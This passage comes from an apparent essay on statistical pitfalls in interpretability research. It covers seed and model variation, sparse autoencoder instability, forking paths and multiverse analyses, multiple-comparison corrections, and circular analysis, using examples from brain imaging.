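Trott tested position and development on a very simple kind of head, which attends to the previous token. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. Trott ran ten English stories through every model at 16 points in training and measured the average share of attention each head gave to the previous token.

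The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott measured where the heads attended but didn't test whether the models relied on them. Trott also chose an easy case on purpose, because if findings about such a basic function didn't carry over between seeds, findings about something like sarcasm probably would not either.

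Individual neurons seem to be less consistent across training runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared neurons in models trained from five different seeds, using 100 million tokens, and found that only 1 to 5 percent had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so using one introduces another seed.

Researchers have a reason to describe a mechanism by what its parts do, since a list of head numbers may be out of date by the next checkpoint. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the indirect-object task, individual heads gained and lost roles, sometimes late in training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Similar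 algorithms also appeared in models of very different sizes. However, the study used only 70 to 200 prompts per task and covered one model family. The tasks were also simple, and Tigges and colleagues hoped to see the result confirmed for more complex circuits.

There are reasonable objections to the concern that findings about one model may not hold for others. A researcher may want to understand only one important model, as a doctor wants to understand one patient. Trott accepts this but argues that most of the field is looking for general findings. Automated searches could also make it easy to study each new model from scratch, but Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models differ to make sense of all the results.

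### Steering methods in up to 36 models

Some steering methods work in one model and fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. The original study reported results only for the first Llama family. *Steering off Course* found that DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1's accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 26 to 32 percent. On the same test, it gave no gain in comparable Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo models, and it lowered the accuracy of the largest Qwen 2 model from 44 to 39 percent.

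The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, into a single list of numbers that is meant to let the model do the task without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried them on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, and counted how often each method recovered at least 90 percent of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. Function vectors reached that threshold in 20 percent of model-task combinations under default settings, and in 52 percent after a search for the best settings. Task vectors reached it in 35 percent. These figures favor the methods, because the team reported the result from the best layer in each case.

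Prompts also affect steering within a single model. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that success varied widely across inputs, and that some concepts became hard to steer after reasonable changes to the prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, and the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. All seven types worked on average, but they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples.

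The 2024 study also found that steerability depended mostly on the dataset and less on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this finding came from only two chat models, whose results correlated strongly. Da Silva and colleagues' much larger differences between models came from tests of other methods, so the findings don't directly conflict. But they suggest that agreement between two models is weak evidence of how a third will behave.

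### A sparsity figure checked in 23 models

In November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reported that a model could do without most of its neurons on any given token. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the researchers kept the 320 most active (7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. The result became part of a wider argument that neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers had assumed.

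Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported a check of the figure in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The check fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

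| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The original percentage also depended on which neurons the researchers counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is active on every token, and Goodfire's test left it untouched. Once inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12 percent to stay within the limit.

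Goodfire's measurement was not wrong, and the check supports the idea that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons at a time. But the 7.8 percent figure doesn't apply to language models in general, and a smaller share doesn't mean there are fewer neurons to read when explaining a larger model.

Researchers who test more models still have to choose which text to test them on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from, and proposed trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Results on ordinary text may be least informative about unexpected behavior, which interpretability researchers often hope to anticipate.

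### Choosing the sample and stating the scope

The sarcasm researcher could put these findings to use as follows.

1. Write down which sentences and which models the claim should cover, before choosing any prompts.
2. Collect many templates with a few sentences each, in preference to many sentences from a few templates. Ask other people for some of them, and include sarcasm that doesn't begin with praise.
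3. Report the result for each template as well as the average, and say on how many prompts the effect ran backwards.
4. Rerun the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, drawing whole templates at random if the claim is meant to cover new wordings. Report how often head 4 in layer 8 comes first. For a circuit, give the mean overlap, the circuit's size and its error.
5. Repeat the study on other seeds, then on another size, then on another model family. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a difference. Developers release few models with several seeds, but the smaller Pythia models have nine.
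6. Decide beforehand what would count as the same finding in another model. A head with the same function at a similar depth is a reasonable standard, but a head with the same number is not.
7. State what the evidence covers next to the main claim.

A researcher who can't do all of this can still do the last step. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an online post, labels its work exploratory and reports using two models, one seed and tests of 15 to 36 questions. It presents each number as "a worked example instead of a measurement".

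For the sarcasm study, an honest statement might read: "In one released copy of GPT-2 small, patching head 4 in layer 8 made the next word more cheerful in 18 of 20 sentence pairs. All 20 pairs came from two templates. We have not tested other wordings, seeds or models."

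## Choosing layers, token positions and dictionary settings

Suppose the sarcasm researcher now uses sparse autoencoders to look for a sarcasm feature. The researcher plans to find the latent that best separates the sarcastic sentences from their sincere counterparts, then steer GPT-2 small with it to see whether the text turns sarcastic. This requires choosing at least seven settings. Each has a reasonable default, but the researcher can unintentionally drift toward a value that favors the hypothesis.

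| Setting | A usual choice and the reason for it | How a favorable value can slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | A middle layer, because earlier papers used it | Looking at all 12, then giving the usual reason for the one that worked |
| Token position | The last token, because the model predicts the next word from it | Moving to "meeting" when the last token shows little |
| Dictionary size | A public dictionary that other people have studied | Browsing sizes until one contains a latent that reads as sarcasm |
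| Sparsity level | Few active latents per token, which makes each token easier to explain | Keeping the level with the cleanest examples |
| Activation threshold | Counting only strong activations, to reduce noise | Raising the cutoff until the sincere sentences drop out |
| Steering strength | Strong enough to change the text without garbling it | Showing only the strength at which the text sounds sarcastic |
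| Seed | Whichever one the dictionary came with | Retraining after a disappointing run but not after a good one |

Reusing an earlier paper's choice removes some of this temptation. In their study of dictionary size, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used layer 8 of GPT-2 small because a previous study had. But a whole line of research can then depend on one choice that nobody has tested.

### Counting the paths

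Say the researcher would accept any of the 12 layers, 3 token positions, 4 dictionary sizes and 3 sparsity levels. That makes

12 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 analyses

and the paper may show one of them. With two activation thresholds and three steering strengths there are 2,592, and with five seeds 12,960. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, counted the paths through a medical study in the same way. They asked whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect later complications, and five ordinary choices gave 48 analyses. They also point out that different analyses of the same data tend to give related results, so 432 analyses are not 432 separate chances of a fluke.

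A researcher can benefit from a choice of settings without running an experiment on each one. The public website Neuronpedia displays latents from many dictionaries next to the text that activates them most. Someone who browses it for a sarcasm latent and then runs one careful experiment on the best-looking candidate has already searched across layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, which makes the choice of latent a forking path.

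### What changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a dictionary depends on its random starting weights. They trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed, and then matched latents between dictionaries. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activations. They counted a latent as shared if matching by either direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

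Only 30 percent of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds. The share was 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, using dictionaries a quarter of that size. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these had convincing labels. One was described as responding to an abbreviated country name in US Supreme Court citations, with an explanation score of 0.87 out of 1, but the latent it was matched with in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

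The design of the autoencoder matters too. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. An older design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, discourages activation in general without fixing a number. Paulo and Belrose found the L1-trained designs steadier across seeds than TopK, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got the same ranking in GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. Some of their results, all for dictionaries of 16,384 latents at layer 7:

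| Design | Active latents per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cutoff for each latent) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

The steadiest design also reproduces the activations least accurately, so a researcher can defend either choice.

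In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite ranking. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents, and TopK and a close variant were the most consistent designs. They tuned each design for the highest consistency, so 0.80 is a best case, and it doesn't mean that 80 percent of latents were shared. They attribute the older design's lower score partly to its many rarely active latents. So even the ranking of designs varies with the model, the tuning and the measure.

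Sharing a seed can also make dictionaries agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group find matching latents in neighboring layers.

### What changes with size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse repeated something already there.

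Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents were finer versions of existing ones. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

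Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. A small dictionary might represent a blue square with two active latents, one for "blue" and one for "square", while a larger one can use a single latent for "blue square". Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that an "Einstein" latent broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that the choice of size is subjective and should suit the task.

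For the sarcasm researcher, a small dictionary might have a latent for negative tone, a large one might have a latent for mock enthusiasm about work, and one of intermediate size might have a latent that looks like sarcasm. Finding that latent at one dictionary size provides little evidence about how the model divides up the concept.

### What changes with sparsity and training data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that some sparsity levels are incorrect, although researchers often treat sparsity as a trade-off in which fewer active latents give a simpler description and more give a more accurate one. They made artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average. A dictionary with 11 active latents recovered all the features. With 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features. With 5, every latent mixed several features.

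Reconstruction error, the usual quality check, would not have revealed the fault. At 5 active latents, the faulty dictionary had a lower error (2.73) than a dictionary built from the true features (4.88). Mixing features that tend to occur together lets a dictionary describe more with fewer latents, so training favors it. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, dictionaries were best at picking out known concepts with around 200 active latents, but many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain disappointing steering results, since adding a mixed latent pushes the model toward several concepts at once.

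Stability, by contrast, favors sparser dictionaries. The sparser TopK dictionaries were more stable in the GPT-2 results above, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline in stability in Pythia 70M as more latents are active per token. About 64 percent of latents were stable across three seeds with 64 active per token, 56 percent with 128, and 3 percent with 256. With 256, most latents had almost stopped activating, but even among the live ones only about 16 percent were stable. A stable latent is not necessarily correct, because the pressure to mix features is the same for every seed, and a dictionary that is too sparse could learn the same mixtures each time.

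Papers seldom discuss an eighth setting, the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK-style design on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction, the standard test, was already close to the reference at these smaller sizes, so a dictionary can pass that test long before its individual latents are stable. Ghosh and colleagues recommend an explicit reproducibility check when studying single latents, such as the sarcasm latent.

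### Arbitrary choice or useful description

This evidence can be read as showing that a dictionary is a convenient way to divide up a model's activations, with no special reason to think the division is the model's own. Paulo and Belrose prefer this reading, and the results on dictionary size support it. On this view, researchers should replace "the model has a sarcasm feature" with "this dictionary has a latent that tracks sarcasm".

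Gerasimov and colleagues report more hopeful results. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations and compared what stable and unstable latents do. Switching off unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones.

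Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in independent directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, and the 20 in about a quarter of runs. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

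If part of a dictionary is stable, researchers can try to identify it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary, which then reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Lim and colleagues looked for a test that needs only one run. Using six simple statistics, their test ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87 percent of the time, though they excluded latents that matched in some seeds but not others. The best single predictor was how close a latent lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Latents with closer neighbors were more likely to be stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. A version of the test fitted on Pythia 70M reached 77 percent on GPT-2 small, which is accurate enough for screening but not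 for establishing that a particular latent is stable.

The hopeful reading seems right for a large part of a typical dictionary, but less so for rare concepts. In Song and colleagues' data, matched latents that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most active ones. A sarcasm latent might be rare, and only retraining will show whether it comes back. Its label is not enough to tell, because when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations could still score highly even though the stable share of latents collapsed.

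### Running every defensible analysis

A researcher who can't justify choosing one of the 432 specifications, or complete combinations of choices, can report the results for all of them. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed this for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, because researchers can process the same raw data into many different datasets. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced the specification curve as a way to display the results. For the sarcasm latent, the procedure would go as follows.

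1. Fix the question and the score. Here the score could be how accurately a latent tells new sarcastic sentences from sincere ones.
2. List the options for each setting, with a reason for each. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, advises including only reasonable specifications that test the same question.
3. Write a rule for finding the latent in each dictionary, using separate sentences from those that supply the score. Latent 5,012 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 5,012 in another.
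4. Run all the combinations, or a random sample if there are too many. The 432 analyses need 144 dictionaries, because the three token positions can share them.
5. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve. Underneath, mark which layer, position, size and sparsity produced each score.
6. Look for settings that cluster at one end of the curve.
7. Shuffle the labels "sarcastic" and "sincere", repeat the whole analysis several hundred times, and compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

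The last step shows what the search would find if there were no real effect. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, researchers asked whether birth order affects how readily people return favors. About 10 percent of specifications gave a significant effect. To check whether chance alone could explain that figure, they shuffled birth order to make 500 comparison datasets. In the sarcasm study, shuffling takes little compute because the researcher can store the activations and change only the labels.

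Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a preregistered multiverse analysis of circuits in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task, varying seven analysis choices. The circuit from each combination of choices, or specification, was summarized in a short statement of its size and dominant layers, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) listed early layers as dominant, and the second most common (28 percent) listed late ones. The choice of score for evaluating circuits mattered most, but fixing it only reduced the disagreement to 59 percent.

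The headline figure needs some care because only 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications produced a circuit that met the threshold, and slightly over half of those used the same score out of four options. Much of the disagreement also came from circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only which layers dominated, disagreement fell to 27 percent. That is still a lot for a question as basic as where in the model the behavior occurs, though the study covers one model and one task.

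### When the settings disagree

Suppose the 432 accuracies run from 48 to 91 percent, with a median of 58. If the results above 80 percent are exactly the 36 from layers 7 to 9 at the last token, they cover all four dictionary sizes and all three sparsity levels. The researcher then has a good case for a narrower claim, that GPT-2 small represents the contrast in those layers at the end of the sentence, whichever dictionary is used, and can test it on new sentences. If the high scores come instead from five unrelated combinations, the 91 percent is probably a result of trying so many.

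Some disagreements arise because the analyses answer different questions. At the word "meeting", the model has not yet processed "I feel so", so a low score there could mean that the model detects sarcasm later. The researcher should report the positions separately. Other disagreements have a technical cause that the researcher can investigate, for example by testing the same settings on artificial data with known features. If there is no reason to prefer one option, the paper should report the range of results and leave the question open.

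Counting how many analyses support a claim is a poor way to decide whether it is true. If 300 of 432 analyses find a sarcasm latent, that doesn't make the claim 69 percent likely, because adding more sizes or layers would change the count. Similarly, Mahale computes no p-value across specifications because they form a grid the researcher designed, not an independent sample.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) raise the main objection to the method in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They question calling the options arbitrary when one may be better justified than the others. For example, if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right about sparsity, a dictionary with 10 active latents per token is not an equal alternative to one with 200, and including it could hide a real sarcasm feature among bad analyses. A researcher can include poor settings on purpose to discredit a finding, or protect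 one by leaving out the settings where it fails.

The objection is a good reason to defend each option, but not to go back to a single analysis. For many settings, such as the choice between layer 7 and layer 8, nobody has a theory that predicts which is better. The researcher can list the options before seeing any results, show the strongly justified ones separately, and let readers exclude those they reject. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025), a tutorial on the method, acknowledges that researchers can add or omit paths selectively, and proposes asking many people to suggest paths. Mandl and colleagues also warn that conflicting results from a multiverse analysis can leave a paper without a clear message, although sometimes that accurately reflects the evidence.

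### What a paper should disclose

A paper about a latent should name the model, layer and token position, and give the dictionary's design, size, average number of active latents, training data and seed. It should state the activation threshold and every steering strength the researcher tried, with sample text from each. The paper must list every setting the researcher looked at, including those seen while browsing public dictionaries, and say whether the researcher made each choice before or after seeing results.

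A paper should also report how well the finding holds up under other settings. Song and colleagues ask for routine consistency scores, preferably broken down by how often latents are active. For a claim about one latent, it is more direct to report how similar its best match is in each of several retrained dictionaries, and whether those matches respond to the same sentences. If the researcher ran a multiverse analysis, Mahale's protocol also includes a source for every option, the share of specifications that support the most common claim, and the number that produced no result, listed by setting. A researcher with little computing power could still test the sarcasm latent in a second public dictionary of a different size and report the result either way.

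## Counting how many components were searched

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. fMRI divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each one. The researchers then tested every voxel for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods, as they would have for a living volunteer.

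The researchers searched 8,064 voxels, and 16 passed a threshold of p < .001. Several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Neighboring voxels also share noise, so false hits tend to clump together and look like an active brain region. When the researchers applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent.

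Every major software package for brain imaging included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In a longer article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues checked five journals and found that 143 of 490 comparable articles from 2008, or 29 percent, had not corrected for multiple tests. They also mention researchers who corrected some comparisons and not others, depending on the results, which makes the correction itself a researcher degree of freedom.

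### How many false hits to expect

The search for a sarcasm head has the same structure, with heads in place of voxels. Suppose that no head in GPT-2 small has anything to do with sarcasm. The researcher averages each head's patching effect over 50 sentence pairs, tests whether the average differs from zero, and counts p < .05 as a hit:

expected false hits = 144 × 0.05 = 7.2

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95^144 = 0.9994

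The second figure assumes that the tests are independent. If the heads' effects are correlated, some searches will produce no false hits and others will produce many, but the average will still be about seven.

A search through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is much larger. With 131,072 useless latents and a threshold of .001, the researcher should expect about 131 false hits, from which they could easily pick four clear examples for a figure. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, warns that someone looking for sentiment in a dictionary of 32,000 latents might find hundreds that seem related to it, most of them false positives. Enkhbayar adds that researchers often report such correlations without allowing for the number of latents they searched.

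The count should also include alternatives that the paper leaves out, so patching 144 heads at three token positions makes 432 tests.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of getting even one false hit:

1. Count the tests.
2. Divide the acceptable error rate, usually .05, by that number.
3. Keep only the results with p-values at or below this limit.

For 144 heads the limit is .05/144, or about .00035.

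The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the share of false hits to expect among the results the researcher keeps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in place *i* out of *m* a limit of (*i*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false hits.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its own limit.
4. Keep that result and all those before it.

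Here is an invented example with ten heads and both error rates set at .05:

| Place | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .001 | .005 | .005 |
| 2 | .004 | .005 | .010 |
| 3 | .016 | .005 | .015 |
| 4 | .018 | .005 | .020 |
| 5 | .030 | .005 | .025 |
| 6 to 10 | .21 or more | .005 | .030 to .050 |

Without a correction, five heads would count as hits. Bonferroni keeps two, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the third head, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth head's p-value is below its limit. A claim about one particular head needs Bonferroni's stricter guarantee. Benjamini-Hochberg is more useful for choosing latents to investigate, where a few mistakes do little harm.

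The third method, a permutation test on the largest statistic, uses the data to estimate how large the best head's statistic would be if no head had an effect. A head's statistic is its average effect divided by the standard error of that average, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of 50 pairs to another.

1. Compute the statistic for all 144 heads and note the largest. Say it is 3.9.
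2. Toss a coin for each sentence pair. On tails, reverse the sign of that pair's effect in all 144 heads at once.
3. Recompute the 144 statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 of these maxima.
5. Count the maxima that reach 3.9, add 1, and divide by 1,000. If six do, p = 7/1,000 = .007.

Reversing signs makes sense if a useless head is as likely to make the output more negative as more positive. If sentence pairs share a template, one coin toss should decide whether to reverse all their signs. Two templates allow only four combinations of signs, so the p-value could never fall below .25, however many sentences the researcher wrote.

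The permutation test is the best of the three for correlated components. Heads in one model are correlated because later heads use earlier heads' outputs, and several may do much the same job. If all 144 heads were identical, the researcher would be running only one test, but Bonferroni would still require a p-value of .00035. The permutation test would require only .05, because step 2 treats every head alike and so preserves the relations between them. Bennett and colleagues make the same criticism of Bonferroni for brain scans, where it can eliminate valid results. Benjamini-Hochberg still works under many kinds of positive correlation, although the actual share of false hits can then vary a lot between searches.

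Mandl and colleagues describe a medical study that reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with a p-value of .0034. But the study had also tested many other foods. When other researchers repeatedly shuffled the babies' sexes and looked at the smallest p-value across all the foods, it was .0034 or lower about 28 percent of the time.

Enkhbayar used knockoffs, a different method for correlated latents. It gives each latent an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other latents but is built without the sentiment labels. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts sentiment better than its twin by a sufficient margin. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10 percent. The guarantee on that rate depends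 on a bell-curve approximation for the latents, which is questionable for latents that are zero much of the time. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations, but the test can miss real effects, so failing it doesn't show that a latent is noise.

### Why the winner shrinks

These corrections help a researcher decide whether the best head has any effect, but they don't correct the estimate of that effect's size. If none of the 144 heads has an effect and their estimates are independent, the largest average will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.1, the best head would appear to have an effect of 0.26. Its expected effect on new prompts would be zero, because its high average on the first set was due to chance. With 131,072 latents that have no effect, the largest average would typically be roughly 4.5 standard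 errors above zero.

A stricter threshold prevents more false hits, but it also exaggerates the weak real effects that pass, so they tend to shrink when measured again. Suppose a head's true effect is 2 standard errors. To pass the Bonferroni limit for 144 heads, its measured effect must reach about 3.6, which happens only about 6 percent of the time. When it passes, its measured effect averages about 4, twice the true value. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) gives an example from brain imaging. If the true correlation between a brain region and a personality trait is .4, a study of 20 people with a threshold of .005 will detect it only 13 percent of the time, and the correlations it detects will average .69.

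*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, reports that the inflation is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the leading candidates are nearly tied. It also finds that when one candidate is clearly ahead, the inflation is small and correcting for it can make the estimate worse. When candidates are nearly tied, some corrections make the effect look too small. The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

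### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Circular analysis, or double dipping, is neuroscientists' term for using the same data to select something and then to measure it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42 percent), and another 20 (14 percent) gave too little information to tell. The distortion could be small, and a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis, so they didn't conclude that all these papers were wrong.

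But the distortion can be very large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues analyzed brain scans of people judging either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to choose voxels that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgment with more than 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers.

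The researchers had separated the training data from the test data, but only after choosing the voxels. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the kind of judgment also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. The circular analysis had made the false finding about judgments look as good as the real one about objects. The sarcasm researcher would make the same mistake by using all 50 pairs to pick the latents that best separate sarcastic from sincere sentences, then setting aside ten of those pairs to test a probe on the latents.

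Kriegeskorte and colleagues also show that correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D, and located it by comparing A with D, using a proper correction. When they then compared A with B in the same data, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five or so. The search had tended to select voxels where noise raised the response to A.

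### The "voodoo correlations" dispute

The best-known argument over circular analysis began with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), which first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul and colleagues had noticed correlations as high as .96 between brain activity and traits such as proneness to anxiety. Because scans and questionnaires are imprecise, the researchers estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship would rarely produce an observed correlation above about .75.

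Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated these figures. Of the 52 studies, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To illustrate the problem, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other financial instruments over ten days. When they kept only the instruments with the strongest correlations, the average correlation was −.87.

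Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that searching the whole brain for a correlation is a valid one-step test, and that researchers report the correlation afterwards only to describe the result. Their simulation of studies of typical size rarely produced large correlations from noise alone. They also estimated the bias at a modest .12, using the studies Vul and colleagues had collected. But Vul and colleagues had already warned that the studies without circular analyses were a poor standard of comparison, because most of them had also been published because they found something significant.

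Other replies questioned how new or central the problem was. In a 2009 discussion of the paper, Nicole Lazar classed the problem as a form of selection bias, which is neither new nor specific to brain scans. Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were inflated, perhaps even more than Vul and colleagues had suggested, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds.

Five participants in the debate, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and Vul, later set out what they could agree on in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They concluded that slight distortions are common and severe errors less so, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size. They disagreed about whether papers should ever print such estimates, but agreed that any printed estimate needs a warning. So Lieberman and colleagues had a good defense of the claim that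 many of these correlations exist, but not of their size. The same distinction applies when a sarcasm head passes a corrected test and the paper's abstract reports the effect size from that same test.

### A sentiment signal in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an AI counterpart to the salmon scan. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and summarized each layer by its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Then they tested every component in every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the .05 level, as if the untrained network represented sentiment.

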